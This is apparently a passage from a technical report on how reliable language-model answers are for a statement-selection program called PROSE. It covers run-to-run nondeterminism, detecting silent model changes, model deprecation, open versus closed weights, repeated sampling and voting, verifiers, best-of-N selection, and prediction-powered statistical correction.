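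The main cause is that a server processes many customers' requests together in batches. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and add up the parts at the end, which changes the order of the additions. He's code multiplies one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then with 2,047 other rows, and gets different results for the same row. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a customer's scores can change because other customers sent more requests.

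These differences are usually tiny, and they change the reply only when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. But a long reply has many chances for a near tie, and once one token changes, the model continues from different text. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. He got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so replies can vary between runs without being wrong.

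The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical. It also slows the software, because a single order is not the fastest for every batch size. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work to offer repeatable replies in SGLang, a program for running language models on one's own machines.

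A fixed seed does not have the same effect. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes the random selection of tokens repeatable but does not remove the rounding differences in the scores from which the system selects. OpenAI's warning about its seed setting was therefore accurate.

### How much the variation matters

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight common tasks, with settings that should have made the replies repeatable. Accuracy differed by up to 15% between runs. The gap reached 70% when they compared taking the best of the ten answers to each question with taking the worst. None of the models had repeatable accuracy on every task.

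A model's average score can stay steady across runs while many of its individual answers change. On one task in *Eureka* (2024), a comparison of large models, 16.7% of the cases had different outcomes across three runs of an early version of GPT-4o, although the standard error of its average score was only 0.8 points out of 100. On another task the share was 1.3%. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5's success rate was close to 96% in each of three runs, but the number of valid test cases changed for 10 of the 43 requirements. This variation is acceptable to someone who publishes an average, but a sorting algorithm, or a resident who disputes her score, depends on the single answer.

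The size of the effect also depends on the model's confidence. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several processors and models, and found that they hardly varied when close to 0 or 1 but varied significantly between about 0.2 and 0.8. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's servers for two weeks, and the probabilities of the possible next tokens kept fluctuating around their averages.

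PROSE's scoring is mostly unaffected by this because it averages the possible scores, weighted by probability. If 0.02 of probability moves from a score of 4 to a score of 5, the average rises by only 0.02. A program that used only the most likely score could jump a full level when two scores were nearly tied. But PROSE still checks whether each person reaches the required score, so someone just below it in one run could be above it in the next. Its generative queries lack this protection because they return text, which can't be averaged.

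*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) sensibly replies to the critics that a controlled process does not need every model call to be repeatable, as long as the variation does not reach the results that the process treats as authoritative. The simplest way to arrange this is to ask the model once, save the answer and reuse it, so that rerunning the rest of the program always gives the same result. The resident's score will then stay the same, but the saved score may be a bad one by chance.

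### Changes behind a fixed name

Variation from rounding has no consistent direction, and a user can estimate it by repeating a query. A change to the model is harder to deal with because it can make every earlier measurement obsolete at once.

In the best-known example, from 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. *PromptResponse* (2026) repeats these figures. The result shows that an update can ruin performance on a particular task, so nobody should assume that an error rate measured on one version holds for the next. People often cite the study as proof that models change secretly, but it compared two openly different versions, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, so it is not evidence that a dated snapshot changes.

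Unannounced changes happen, sometimes without the owner's knowledge. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies for weeks in 2025 before anyone identified them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Also in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered hidden instructions three times, which xAI blamed on rogue employees and a bad update.

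Users can look for such changes from outside. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) statistically compares two sets of replies to the same prompts. One set comes from a reference, such as the published weights of an open model or the same service at an earlier date, and the other comes from the service under test. The test counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose replies from the same set match at 20 positions on average, and replies from different sets at only 14. The test adds the averages for the two sets and subtracts twice the average between them, which gives 20 + 20 − 28 = 12. If both sets came from the same model, the result would be close to 0.

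To decide whether 12 is too large to be chance, the user can shuffle the replies between the piles many times and recalculate the number each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a number that large, the test has detected a difference. With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test's median power, or chance of catching an altered model, was 77.4%. The alterations included watermarking and quantization (storing the weights with fewer digits to save money). The test was much less likely to detect the mildest form of quantization.

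Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The eleven included every service from Perplexity, whose version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A service that differs from the original is not necessarily worse, since the size of the difference was only moderately related to the change in accuracy on coding problems.

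Nobody outside the company can check a closed model's service against the model's weights, but users can compare the service with its own past, or a reseller's version with the owner's. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared unofficial resellers' versions with the owners' and found that one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" gave statistically different answers from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. The paper also warns that passing the test does not certify a reseller as honest, because the result applies only to the prompts tested.

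### Watching a model over time

Comparing hundreds of replies every hour would be expensive. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team devised a cheaper method for services that reveal token probabilities. It sends the letter "x", requests one token, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. It then compares the averages from the latest 24 requests with those from the previous 24. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training.

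The team watched 189 services for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, none in the 19 services that OpenAI ran. The other providers averaged about one change per service per year. At that rate, OpenAI's services would have had about seven while the team was watching, so chance is unlikely to explain why they had none. One of the 19 was a dated GPT-4o snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which remained steady from June to December. GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure, by contrast, had one suspected change. The method could not show whether Microsoft had changed the model, the software or the hardware.

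These results are better for OpenAI than the critics' argument would suggest, but they do not prove that nothing changed. To avoid false alarms, the team counted only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above a service's usual fluctuations, so the test could have missed smaller changes. It also checks only the first token, so it could miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as one that makes replies shorter.

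The 2026 paper's method needs no probabilities because it uses the near ties that make replies unstable. The program sends many short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. On these prompts, two tokens are almost equally likely, and even a slight change to the model will usually break the tie. If the service used to alternate between two answers and now always gives one of them, something has changed. Chauvin, Lalanne and their co-authors used this method to monitor 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

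The sample excluded expensive services, so we can learn little from it about the leading closed models. The method also failed on two services that hide the model's reasoning, because it needs the first words the model produces. It would fail in the same way on any closed reasoning model that reveals only the final answer.

A company could in principle use cryptography to prove that a reply came from a particular model without revealing the weights. But these proofs are slow, and they require the company's cooperation. zkLLM, one such system, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Until such proofs become practical, a customer who needs certainty that GPT-4o has not changed has to trust OpenAI.

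### When the owner withdraws the model

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available through its API. On 14 October, OpenAI gave notice that it will shut down two dated snapshots of the model, including the one PROSE used, on 14 January 2027. It recommends replacing them with a newer model, gpt-6-luna.

That is three months' notice, although OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models is six. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 got six months, as did GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised coding model for which the minimum is three. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both got three. OpenAI lists the dates without giving a reason. Its policy allows a faster timeline when safety or compliance concerns require one, and it may have relied on that exception or may no longer class these older models as generally available. Customers who planned around six months had half the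 time they expected.

OpenAI has given far shorter notice in the past. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reports that the company announced on a Monday that it would end support for Codex, an earlier model for writing code, by that Thursday. About a hundred academic papers had used Codex. The two versions of GPT-3.5 that Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested are also no longer available, as Michaelov and colleagues note, so nobody can repeat that part of the study.

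OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. That might help a company whose product depends on GPT-4o, but probably not a graduate student who wants to check a published result.

After 14 January, ordinary customers will not be able to get GPT-4o's score for a new person or a new statement. Anyone who has saved its earlier scores can still ask people the same questions later and see how far off the scores were. Without new queries, though, the largest scoring error, β in PROSE's theorem, will be even harder to establish. An estimate of β for gpt-6-luna would measure a different system.

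### What snapshots and saved answers restore

Vilhuber (2024), in *Reproducibility in an AI World*, compares these difficulties with those researchers already face when using commercial software or any outside service. The comparison is fair with regard to access, since researchers have long published results from statistics packages whose code they could not read. But the formula for a regression is public, so a sceptic can run the same data through another package, which should give the same coefficients. No public formula defines how far a reviewer agrees with a sentence, so if a second language model gives a different score, the sceptic does not know which is wrong.

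A dated snapshot protects users from announced updates, and the monitoring results suggest that OpenAI's snapshots have been stable while available. Michaelov and colleagues want providers to offer a choice of exact version, lasting access to old versions, and some assurance that they will keep both promises. They know of no company that offers all three. OpenAI nearly meets the first condition but is about to fail the second by ending access to GPT-4o.

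Saved answers last longer than any model snapshot. If PROSE's operators published every prompt and reply, anyone could rerun the ordinary code to confirm that it turns those replies into that list, and could look for absurd scores. This is much more than most users of closed models provide, and it takes almost no effort, although prompts that contain people's comments may raise privacy problems. The published record would preserve false scores along with true ones, and it would not show whether GPT-4o would have returned the same scores on another day.

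### Open weights

The critics prefer models whose weights anyone can download. A saved copy of the weights doesn't change unless its holder changes it, and no company can withdraw it. With software like SGLang's repeatable mode, the holder can also get identical replies to identical prompts. Researchers can read the probability of every possible token, not only the 20 most likely.

These advantages largely disappear when someone else runs the model. Michaelov and colleagues suggest renting open-weight models from hosting companies and write that this resolves the problem of changing versions, but the monitoring evidence contradicts them. Of the 37 changes that Chauvin and Le Merrer's team suspected, 34 affected open-weight models. When the team asked hosts about earlier changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The 11 unfaithful Llama services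 in Gao and colleagues' audit also offered a model with public weights. On this evidence, a dated snapshot from OpenAI was a more stable oracle in 2025 than many rented copies of an open model.

Unlike a customer of a closed model, a user who rents an open-weight model from a host can check the host's replies against a reference. Anyone with enough hardware can run the published weights for an afternoon, collect some replies and test whether the host's match. Running the model permanently is harder, and Gao and colleagues observe that most people who want to use the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, have to go through a third party because of its size.

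Defenders of closed models reply that the best models are closed. Bisbee and Spirling (2025), in *No Big Deal*, describe a trade-off between the transparency of open models and the performance of proprietary ones, but they also ask whether researchers always need the state of the art. PROSE probably doesn't, since GPT-4o is a model from 2024 and by late 2026 matching it is no longer hard for an open-weight model. The relevant comparison is how well each model predicts people's ratings, which general rankings don't measure. Michaelov and colleagues go further, arguing that reported performance alone is generally not a good reason to choose a closed model. That seems right for scores from a company's own announcement, but less convincing when users have tested both models on a random sample of their own queries and the closed one made half as many mistakes. If those mistakes affect people,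 an oracle that is right more often may well be the better choice, even if it is somewhat less repeatable.

### Repeating an answer does not make it right

An open model can misread the reviewer with two months of nausea just as GPT-4o can, and with repeatable software it will misread her the same way each time. Michaelov and colleagues say that open weights cannot guarantee that a model performs well on the inputs it receives. Performance also depends on the task. In Polytechnique Insights' *Is generative AI a boon for research*, Arnault Chatelain, one of Ollion's co-authors, says language models are good at detecting the tone of an article but much less effective at more complicated tasks, such as detecting rhetorical forms.

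Perfect repeatability can prevent a program from reducing errors by asking again and taking the majority answer. A user who gets the same score 100 times from a repeatable model learns no more than from the first reply, and cannot tell from the replies how likely other scores were. With access to the weights, the user can find this out by reading the probabilities or by sampling at a higher temperature.

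The critics are therefore only partly right. A measured error rate for a closed model can become invalid without warning, while one for a downloaded model remains valid as long as the weights, the software and the kind of query stay the same. This makes open models better suited to statistical guarantees, which rest on such measurements, but their error rates still have to be measured. The stability of a downloaded model also does not supply the limit on the worst error that PROSE's theorem requires.

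Michaelov and colleagues make an exception for work in which others can verify the answer, such as a mathematical proof written with a model's help. A reader can check the proof line by line, and it remains valid after the model's developer has shut the model down.

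## The view that many draws can make up for unreliable single answers

Someone who can check a proof needs only one correct proof from a language model, however many failed attempts come before it. Many engineers handle other unreliable answers the same way, by sending a query repeatedly and choosing among the replies. PROSE does this whenever it needs a new statement, because Boehmer and colleagues regard the generative query as much more demanding than the discriminative one, and more prone to invented or biased content.

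### PROSE's pool of candidates

To answer a generative query, PROSE first looks for people who might support the same statement. In the drug-review tests, where each person's share was two words, a 20-word limit meant groups of ten. PROSE forms groups in four ways:

- It picks a person at random and takes the ten people with the most similar views.
- It forms such a group around every person, then draws one group, with odds that give everyone a similar chance of being in it.
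- It grows a group around every person by repeatedly adding whoever keeps the group closest together, then draws one, favouring the tightest.
- It searches all earlier statements for the one with the most supporters among the people still waiting, and takes those supporters.

PROSE uses each of these methods twice. Methods that compare people's views use OpenAI's embeddings of their texts the first time and estimates of how much each person agrees with 50 short statements the second. GPT-4o then writes one statement for each of the eight groups. PROSE adds every earlier statement that fits the word budget, scores all the candidates with the discriminative query, and keeps the one with the most supporters.

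The theorem on approximate queries still holds with any number of extra candidates. Its proof requires only that the pool contain one statement with enough supporters for its length, as counted by the discriminative query. In the earlier example with 14 people, that was a 23-word statement with 12 supporters. Another candidate of at most 23 words can replace it only if the discriminative query counts at least as many supporters for that candidate, which is also enough for its length. Everyone whom the program sets aside with the replacement has at least the required score for it, so their true rating is at most β below that score. The proof is the same whether the extra candidates come from GPT-4o, another model or a person.

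### The arithmetic of many draws

If each draw independently has a probability *p* of being good, the probability that all *k* draws are bad is (1−*p*)^*k*, and the probability of at least one good draw is 1−(1−*p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.1, this is 57% with eight draws and 98.5% with 40. Even a model that is usually wrong can therefore be useful with enough draws, provided that somebody can tell which ones are good.

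*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) made this idea popular. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software, the share of bugs fixed by at least one attempt (called coverage) rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

The formula overestimates coverage when queries differ in difficulty. Suppose the model answers half of all queries correctly one time in five and never answers the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, for which the formula gives 98.5% coverage after 40 draws, but the actual coverage is only about 50%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula with an average *p* always gives an upper limit when difficulty varies. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B solved competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. At that rate, ten attempts should cover 96% of the problems, but they covered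 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

PROSE prompts GPT-4o with a different group of people in each of its eight draws, rather than repeating one prompt. This should help when one group has no good statement in common but another does, though it won't help if GPT-4o is bad at writing statements for any member of a certain minority.

### Taking a vote

A program that has many answers but no way to check them can return the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method for questions that require reasoning. The model reasons through the question several times at a temperature above zero, and the program counts only the final answers. On grade-school word problems, 40 draws raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

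If there are only two possible answers and each draw is right with probability 0.6, a majority of 11 independent draws is right about 75% of the time. That falls to about 25% if each draw is right with probability 0.4, because voting makes the more likely answer even more likely to be chosen. With many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half the votes, as long as the wrong votes are scattered across different answers.

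Bay and Yearick examined 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 mathematics problems. A vote, which picks the most common answer, was right for 45% of the problems, although the model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of them. At least one of the 256 answers was right for 88% of the problems, so the vote missed about half of the problems for which the model had produced a right answer. More draws did not close this gap, since the vote had nearly settled by the 64th.

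Drawing more answers and taking the most common one does not help on questions where the most common answer is false, which happens often on hard questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* overlooks this when it states that accuracy keeps rising with the number of draws, with diminishing returns after about 40. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared single answers with a vote of 64 on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting made a right answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on a few questions outweighed the losses on the rest. Voting is therefore useful for raising average accuracy, but it makes most answers less reliable, which is a problem for anyone who needs an oracle that is reliable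 on every query.

Stronger models have less to gain from voting. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, drew five answers to each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Voting raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0% by correcting 18 of about 28 mistakes and introducing none. Ku calls gains of this size negligible, but removing almost two thirds of the errors would matter for an oracle. However, much of the apparent gain may come from an unusually poor set of first answers. The 97.3% is the score of the first of the five answers, and GPT-5 scored 98.8% elsewhere in the study with a single answer per question. For Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 too, voting only brought the score to within 0.2 points of the model's single-answer score elsewhere in the study.

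*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested seven methods of giving more weight to answers in which the model has more confidence, using eight open-weight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote by a statistically significant margin. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time.

Voting over many draws would help PROSE little. Its discriminative query already averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which gives the same result as averaging a very large number of draws. The generative query is meant to find a statement with many supporters, and the statement that comes up most often may not have many.

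### Disagreement as a warning

Repeated draws can also show which answers to distrust. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues, 2023) draws several replies to the same prompt and looks for contradictions between them. It assumes that facts the model has learned will stay consistent across replies, while invented details will vary (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *SCE*).

Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of this idea on 1,908 sentences from computer-written biographies, using five extra draws per biography. Human annotators had marked 73% of the sentences as at least partly inaccurate. The best method ranked the sentences from most to least suspect with an average precision of 91%, against about 73% for a random ranking. At picking out the accurate sentences, it scored 66%, against about 27% for a random ranking. Disagreement between draws was thus clearly informative, although the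 text came from an older model that made mistakes in most sentences.

The method has to recognise when two replies differ only in wording. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in 2024, does this by grouping replies with the same meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the calculation, in which a smaller language model checks each pair of replies and groups them together if each implies the other. A group containing a share *p* of the replies contributes −*p* log *p*, and the entropy is the sum over all groups. Suppose that, of ten replies about how long a reviewer's nausea lasted, seven give two months (or "about eight weeks") and three give two weeks. The entropy is then 0.61, compared with 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed in meaning.

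*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy can detect only hallucinations that change from draw to draw. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the share of hallucinated answers that had the same meaning in every draw ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on summaries of financial documents. The entropy of these answers was zero, the same as for a correct answer repeated in every draw. Token probabilities revealed some of the remaining uncertainty, but between 21% and 56% of these hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, still looked more certain than the typical non-hallucinated answer.

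Tan and colleagues (2025), whose results Althoubi summarises, compared errors that vary between draws with errors that repeat. When a model's wrong answers varied, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 88% of the time. When all 15 draws repeated the same mistake, this fell to 46%, slightly worse than chance. An engineer can reasonably send a query to a person when the draws disagree, but agreement between them doesn't justify skipping the check.

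### Exact checkers

A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a formal proof against fixed rules. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) treat it as the ideal case for resampling because it never accepts a wrong proof. It may reject a correct proof, for example if it runs out of time, but the program querying the model can usually draw another answer.

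This gives the user a worst-case guarantee without any assumption about the language model. A worse model would only mean more draws or no proof. The guarantee covers the formal statement given to the checker, so someone still has to make sure that it expresses what the user meant.

Few of the queries in this report have such a checker. Ordinary code can enforce PROSE's word limit by counting the words in a statement, but it cannot determine exactly how many of the 80 reviewers would agree with the statement, so PROSE has to rely on GPT-4o's estimates.

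A test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, is less reliable than a proof checker. It is exact on the inputs it contains, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. Stroebl and colleagues describe a task that asked for the positive numbers in a list. One solution wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

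### What a few wrong acceptances do

Suppose 10% of candidates are good, and a checker passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 candidates, it passes 9 of the 10 good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones. Half of what passes is bad, and drawing 1,000 candidates instead of 100 does not change that proportion.

Iyengar gives a formula for a program that picks at random from the candidates that pass. If *a* is the share of all candidates that are good and pass, and *s* is the share that pass, then with *N* draws the program returns a good candidate with probability (*a*/*s*)(1−(1−*s*)^*N*). Here *a* is 0.09 and *s* is 0.18, so the probability is 9% for one draw, 40% for eight and 50% for 40. The chance that the pool contains a good candidate rises from 10% with one draw to 98.5% with 40, but the program's success rate cannot exceed *a*/*s*, which is 50%.

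Improving the checker raises this limit. If it passed only 1% of bad candidates, about 91% of what passed would be good. If the query were harder, so that only 1% of candidates were good, about 92% of what the original checker passed would be bad. Many draws are therefore least trustworthy on hard queries, where people most want to use them. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) similarly points out that the more attempts a mathematics problem takes before one passes, the more likely the pass is a mistake. For example, if a checker passes 1% of wrong answers and only 2% of all answers pass, about half of those that pass are wrong.

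Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests to select programs and a much larger set of tests to determine whether those programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong than those from stronger models. Several weaker models could not have matched the accuracy of a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited draws.

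They then assigned a value of 1 to a correct program and a penalty to a wrong program that passed. When the penalty was 4, the best number of draws was five or fewer for all four models, even though the draws were not penalized. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all. The models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and further draws on the remaining tasks mostly produce wrong programs that happen to pass.

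Better models produce fewer wrong programs, but a larger share of their wrong programs pass the tests. Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes presumably tend to be subtle ones that simple tests miss.

When models write the tests, adding more tests may not help. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied coding tasks that contained a false premise, such as a claim that a list is sorted when it isn't. Tests that a model writes from the same description can share the false premise and so favour the wrong program. With 64 candidate programs, increasing the number of tests from five to 30 barely changed the number of wrong selections on one benchmark and reduced it modestly on another.

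A second language model can also check the answers. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight such judges on Llama-3.1-70B's answers to 500 mathematics problems. On average, the judges accepted 93% of the right answers, but also 51% of the wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine calls instead of a single verdict raised these figures to about 96% and 53%. This was no improvement overall, because most of the judges accepted many of the same wrong answers. But on graduate-level science questions, the same procedure raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.

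A checker can reduce the number of problems solved if there are few candidates. In one of Iyengar's tests, an agent tried to fix software bugs, and a language model estimated whether each fix was correct. With a single attempt, returning every fix solved 32.5% of the bugs. Returning only those that the model rated at 0.5 or higher solved 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them.

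### The highest score flatters the winner

Many systems have a scorer rate *N* candidates and return the one rated highest, with no pass mark. This method is called best-of-*N*. Ku trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate its own reasoning on law school admission questions. Picking the highest-rated of five answers raised accuracy on a new test from 51.9% to 63.6%, while voting reached 55.8%. The two methods differ by only six questions out of 77, which could easily be chance.

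The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a statement in PROSE needs 12 supporters, and each of eight candidates really has ten. Errors in the discriminative query either add two supporters or remove two, with equal probability and independently for each candidate. A single candidate would appear to have 12 supporters, and so wrongly qualify, half the time. With eight candidates, at least one would wrongly qualify 99.6% of the time. Choosing the highest count selects for errors that inflate it, even though each individual count is as accurate as before.

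PROSE's theorem already allows for this, as long as every score is within β of the truth. A larger pool doesn't weaken the theorem, but it can make that assumption harder to satisfy because GPT-4o has more chances to make an unusually large error. Choosing the candidate with the most supporters also makes the program more likely to act on such an error.

Boehmer and colleagues recognised this problem and refused to evaluate PROSE with its own discriminative query, because PROSE would then have chosen its statements to maximise the score used to judge it. Bahuguna measured a similar effect by choosing, for each science question, the number of votes that gave the best accuracy. When Bahuguna used the same answers for choosing and scoring, the two models appeared 2.2 and 2.6 percentage points more accurate than when one half of the answers was used for choosing and the other half for scoring.

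As the pool of answers grows, the highest-scoring answer can get worse and its score more misleading. Iyengar proves that as the number of draws increases, the accuracy of best-of-*N* approaches the accuracy of the answers that receive the very highest scores. In a hypothetical case, 10% of answers are good, and a scorer gives a 6 to 5% of good answers and 2% of bad ones, a 5 to 60% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, and a 4 to the rest. An answer with a 5 is good 57% of the time, but an answer with a 6 is good only 22% of the time, because so many more answers are bad to begin with. Accuracy first rises from 10% with one draw to about 41% with 20, as the program finds more 5s. With further draws it falls towards 22%, because nearly every pool contains a 6.

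Real scorers vary in how reliable their top scores are. One that combined the ratings of many models picked a right answer on 86% to 93% of the mathematics problems in Iyengar's data, compared with about 81% for the judges. On the science questions it picked a right answer only about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to a judge, so its mathematics results would have been a poor guide to its performance there.

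### Is judging easier than producing?

Defenders of repeated sampling can accept all of this and reply that judging an answer is still easier than producing one. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, even if it took an hour to solve. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues more generally that producing an answer requires searching a vast number of possibilities, while judging requires looking at only one. On this argument, anyone who can judge an answer can also produce one, given enough time, by trying candidates until one passes.

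The argument suits PROSE quite well. GPT-4o has to find common ground among ten people within a word limit to write a good statement, but it only has to compare a statement with a single review to judge it. PROSE repeats this comparison for each person, so independent errors in the ratings partly cancel when it counts supporters, though a bias shared across the ratings would not.

However, sudoku has one solution and a clear rule for recognising it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing a right answer becomes easier as the number of right answers grows, but judging answers may not. It compares this to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge can still be hard to locate. Similarly, many sentences would please some group of reviewers, but it can still be hard to judge whether a particular reviewer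 would rate one of them 4 or 5. PROSE's required scores make the program depend on that judgment.

Facts are also difficult to check, because a model that doesn't know where someone was born has little basis for judging a claim about the birthplace. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment where a Qwen model was no better at judging answers to factual questions than at producing them. The paper argues that this reflects how well the training data covered those facts, and that for other facts models are better at judging answers. It also mentions work on different tasks where models were better at producing answers than at judging them. There seems to be no general rule that would let an engineer assume a model is better at judging answers to a new kind of query.

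PROSE's results offer some indirect support. Its mean scores were 9% to 27% higher than those of the clustering method, which does not choose among alternatives. Choosing from a pool may explain part of this difference, but PROSE also forms its groups differently, and GPT-4o provided the scores. The discriminative query's 84% success rate on the Bowling Green votes is better evidence that GPT-4o can judge, since the votes came from people, but it does not show whether GPT-4o judges better than it writes.

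Even where judging is easier, *Rubric Curriculum RL* acknowledges that an approximate judge raises the expected quality of the chosen answer but does not guarantee that it is correct. Higher expected quality is a good reason to use a pool when the goal is a better list of statements, but it gives a person on whom the list depends no assurance about the statement that represents her.

### Measuring the checker

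The right number of draws depends on the checker's error rates, so Iyengar recommends measuring them first. His method, SPLIT, starts with trial tasks, typically with 8 to 64 answers each, and every answer is labelled right or wrong. From these it estimates how often the checker accepts right and wrong answers and how difficulty varies between tasks. It then chooses the models, the number of draws and the amount of checking for a given budget.

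Across seven benchmarks, the best version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight on every comparison. Each fixed rule that Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points on at least one comparison. Iyengar also proves a limit on how much accuracy SPLIT can lose, but with 70 trial tasks and 70 new ones, that limit allows a loss of more than 60 points. The evidence that SPLIT works on tasks like these therefore comes from the test results, because the proven limit guarantees almost nothing at this sample size.

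The measurements also have to be repeated when the model changes. Iyengar compared wrong answers from two Llama models under 19 automatic scorers, and with 16 of them, the stronger model's wrong answers passed a fixed pass mark more often. When he adjusted the mark for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed, the pattern disappeared. PROSE's operators would have to repeat the measurements if they replaced GPT-4o with gpt-6-luna, and they would need labels to do it. An answer key or a large set of tests can supply labels for mathematics problems and computer programs, but the labels for PROSE would have to be people's own ratings of the statements.

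## The view that only human-labelled data can give a guarantee

If people answer a random sample of the queries that a program sends to GPT-4o, comparing their answers with the model's shows how far off the model is on average. A statistician can then correct the model's results without assuming anything about the model, even if it is biased, closed or bad at the task. The guarantee depends on the sample being random and the people's answers being right.

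### Subtracting the model's average error

Suppose a city council has 10,000 comments on a proposed bus lane and wants to know what share of the commenters approve. GPT-4o labels 62% of the comments as approving. The council then asks 200 randomly chosen commenters directly. GPT-4o had labelled 60% of these 200 as approving, but only 52% say they do. The model seems to overstate approval by 8 points, so the council subtracts 8 from 62 and gets 54%.

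Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this correction into a general method, which also works for medians and regression coefficients. Survey statisticians have long used the version for averages, under the name "difference estimator". If *f* is the model's answer and *Y* the person's, the estimate is

mean of *f* over all *N* items − mean of (*f* − *Y*) over the *n* labelled items

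and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (*f* − *Y*) / *n* + variance of *f* / *N*).

The council's 54% also equals the people's 52% plus 2 points, because GPT-4o found approval to be 2 points higher among all the commenters than among the 200. A constant bias therefore doesn't affect the estimate. If GPT-4o had overstated approval by another ten points everywhere, its two figures would have been 72% and 70%, and the estimate would still be 54%.

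Suppose that GPT-4o was wrong about 40 of the 200 people, marking 28 opponents as supporters and 12 supporters as opponents. The variance of *f* − *Y* is then about 0.194 and the margin is 6.2 points. The 200 labels alone would give a margin of 6.9 points. The council would need about 250 labels to reach 6.2 without GPT-4o, so using the model's 10,000 answers saves about 50 phone calls.

A more accurate model saves much more, but a poor one can make the estimate worse than one based on the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by weighting the model's answers according to how well they track the labels, with a weight close to 0 if they hardly do. In the example the best weight is about 0.6, so the council would add 1.2 points to 52% instead of 2. The table shows the margins, in percentage points, for three rates of disagreement, all with the same 8-point overstatement.

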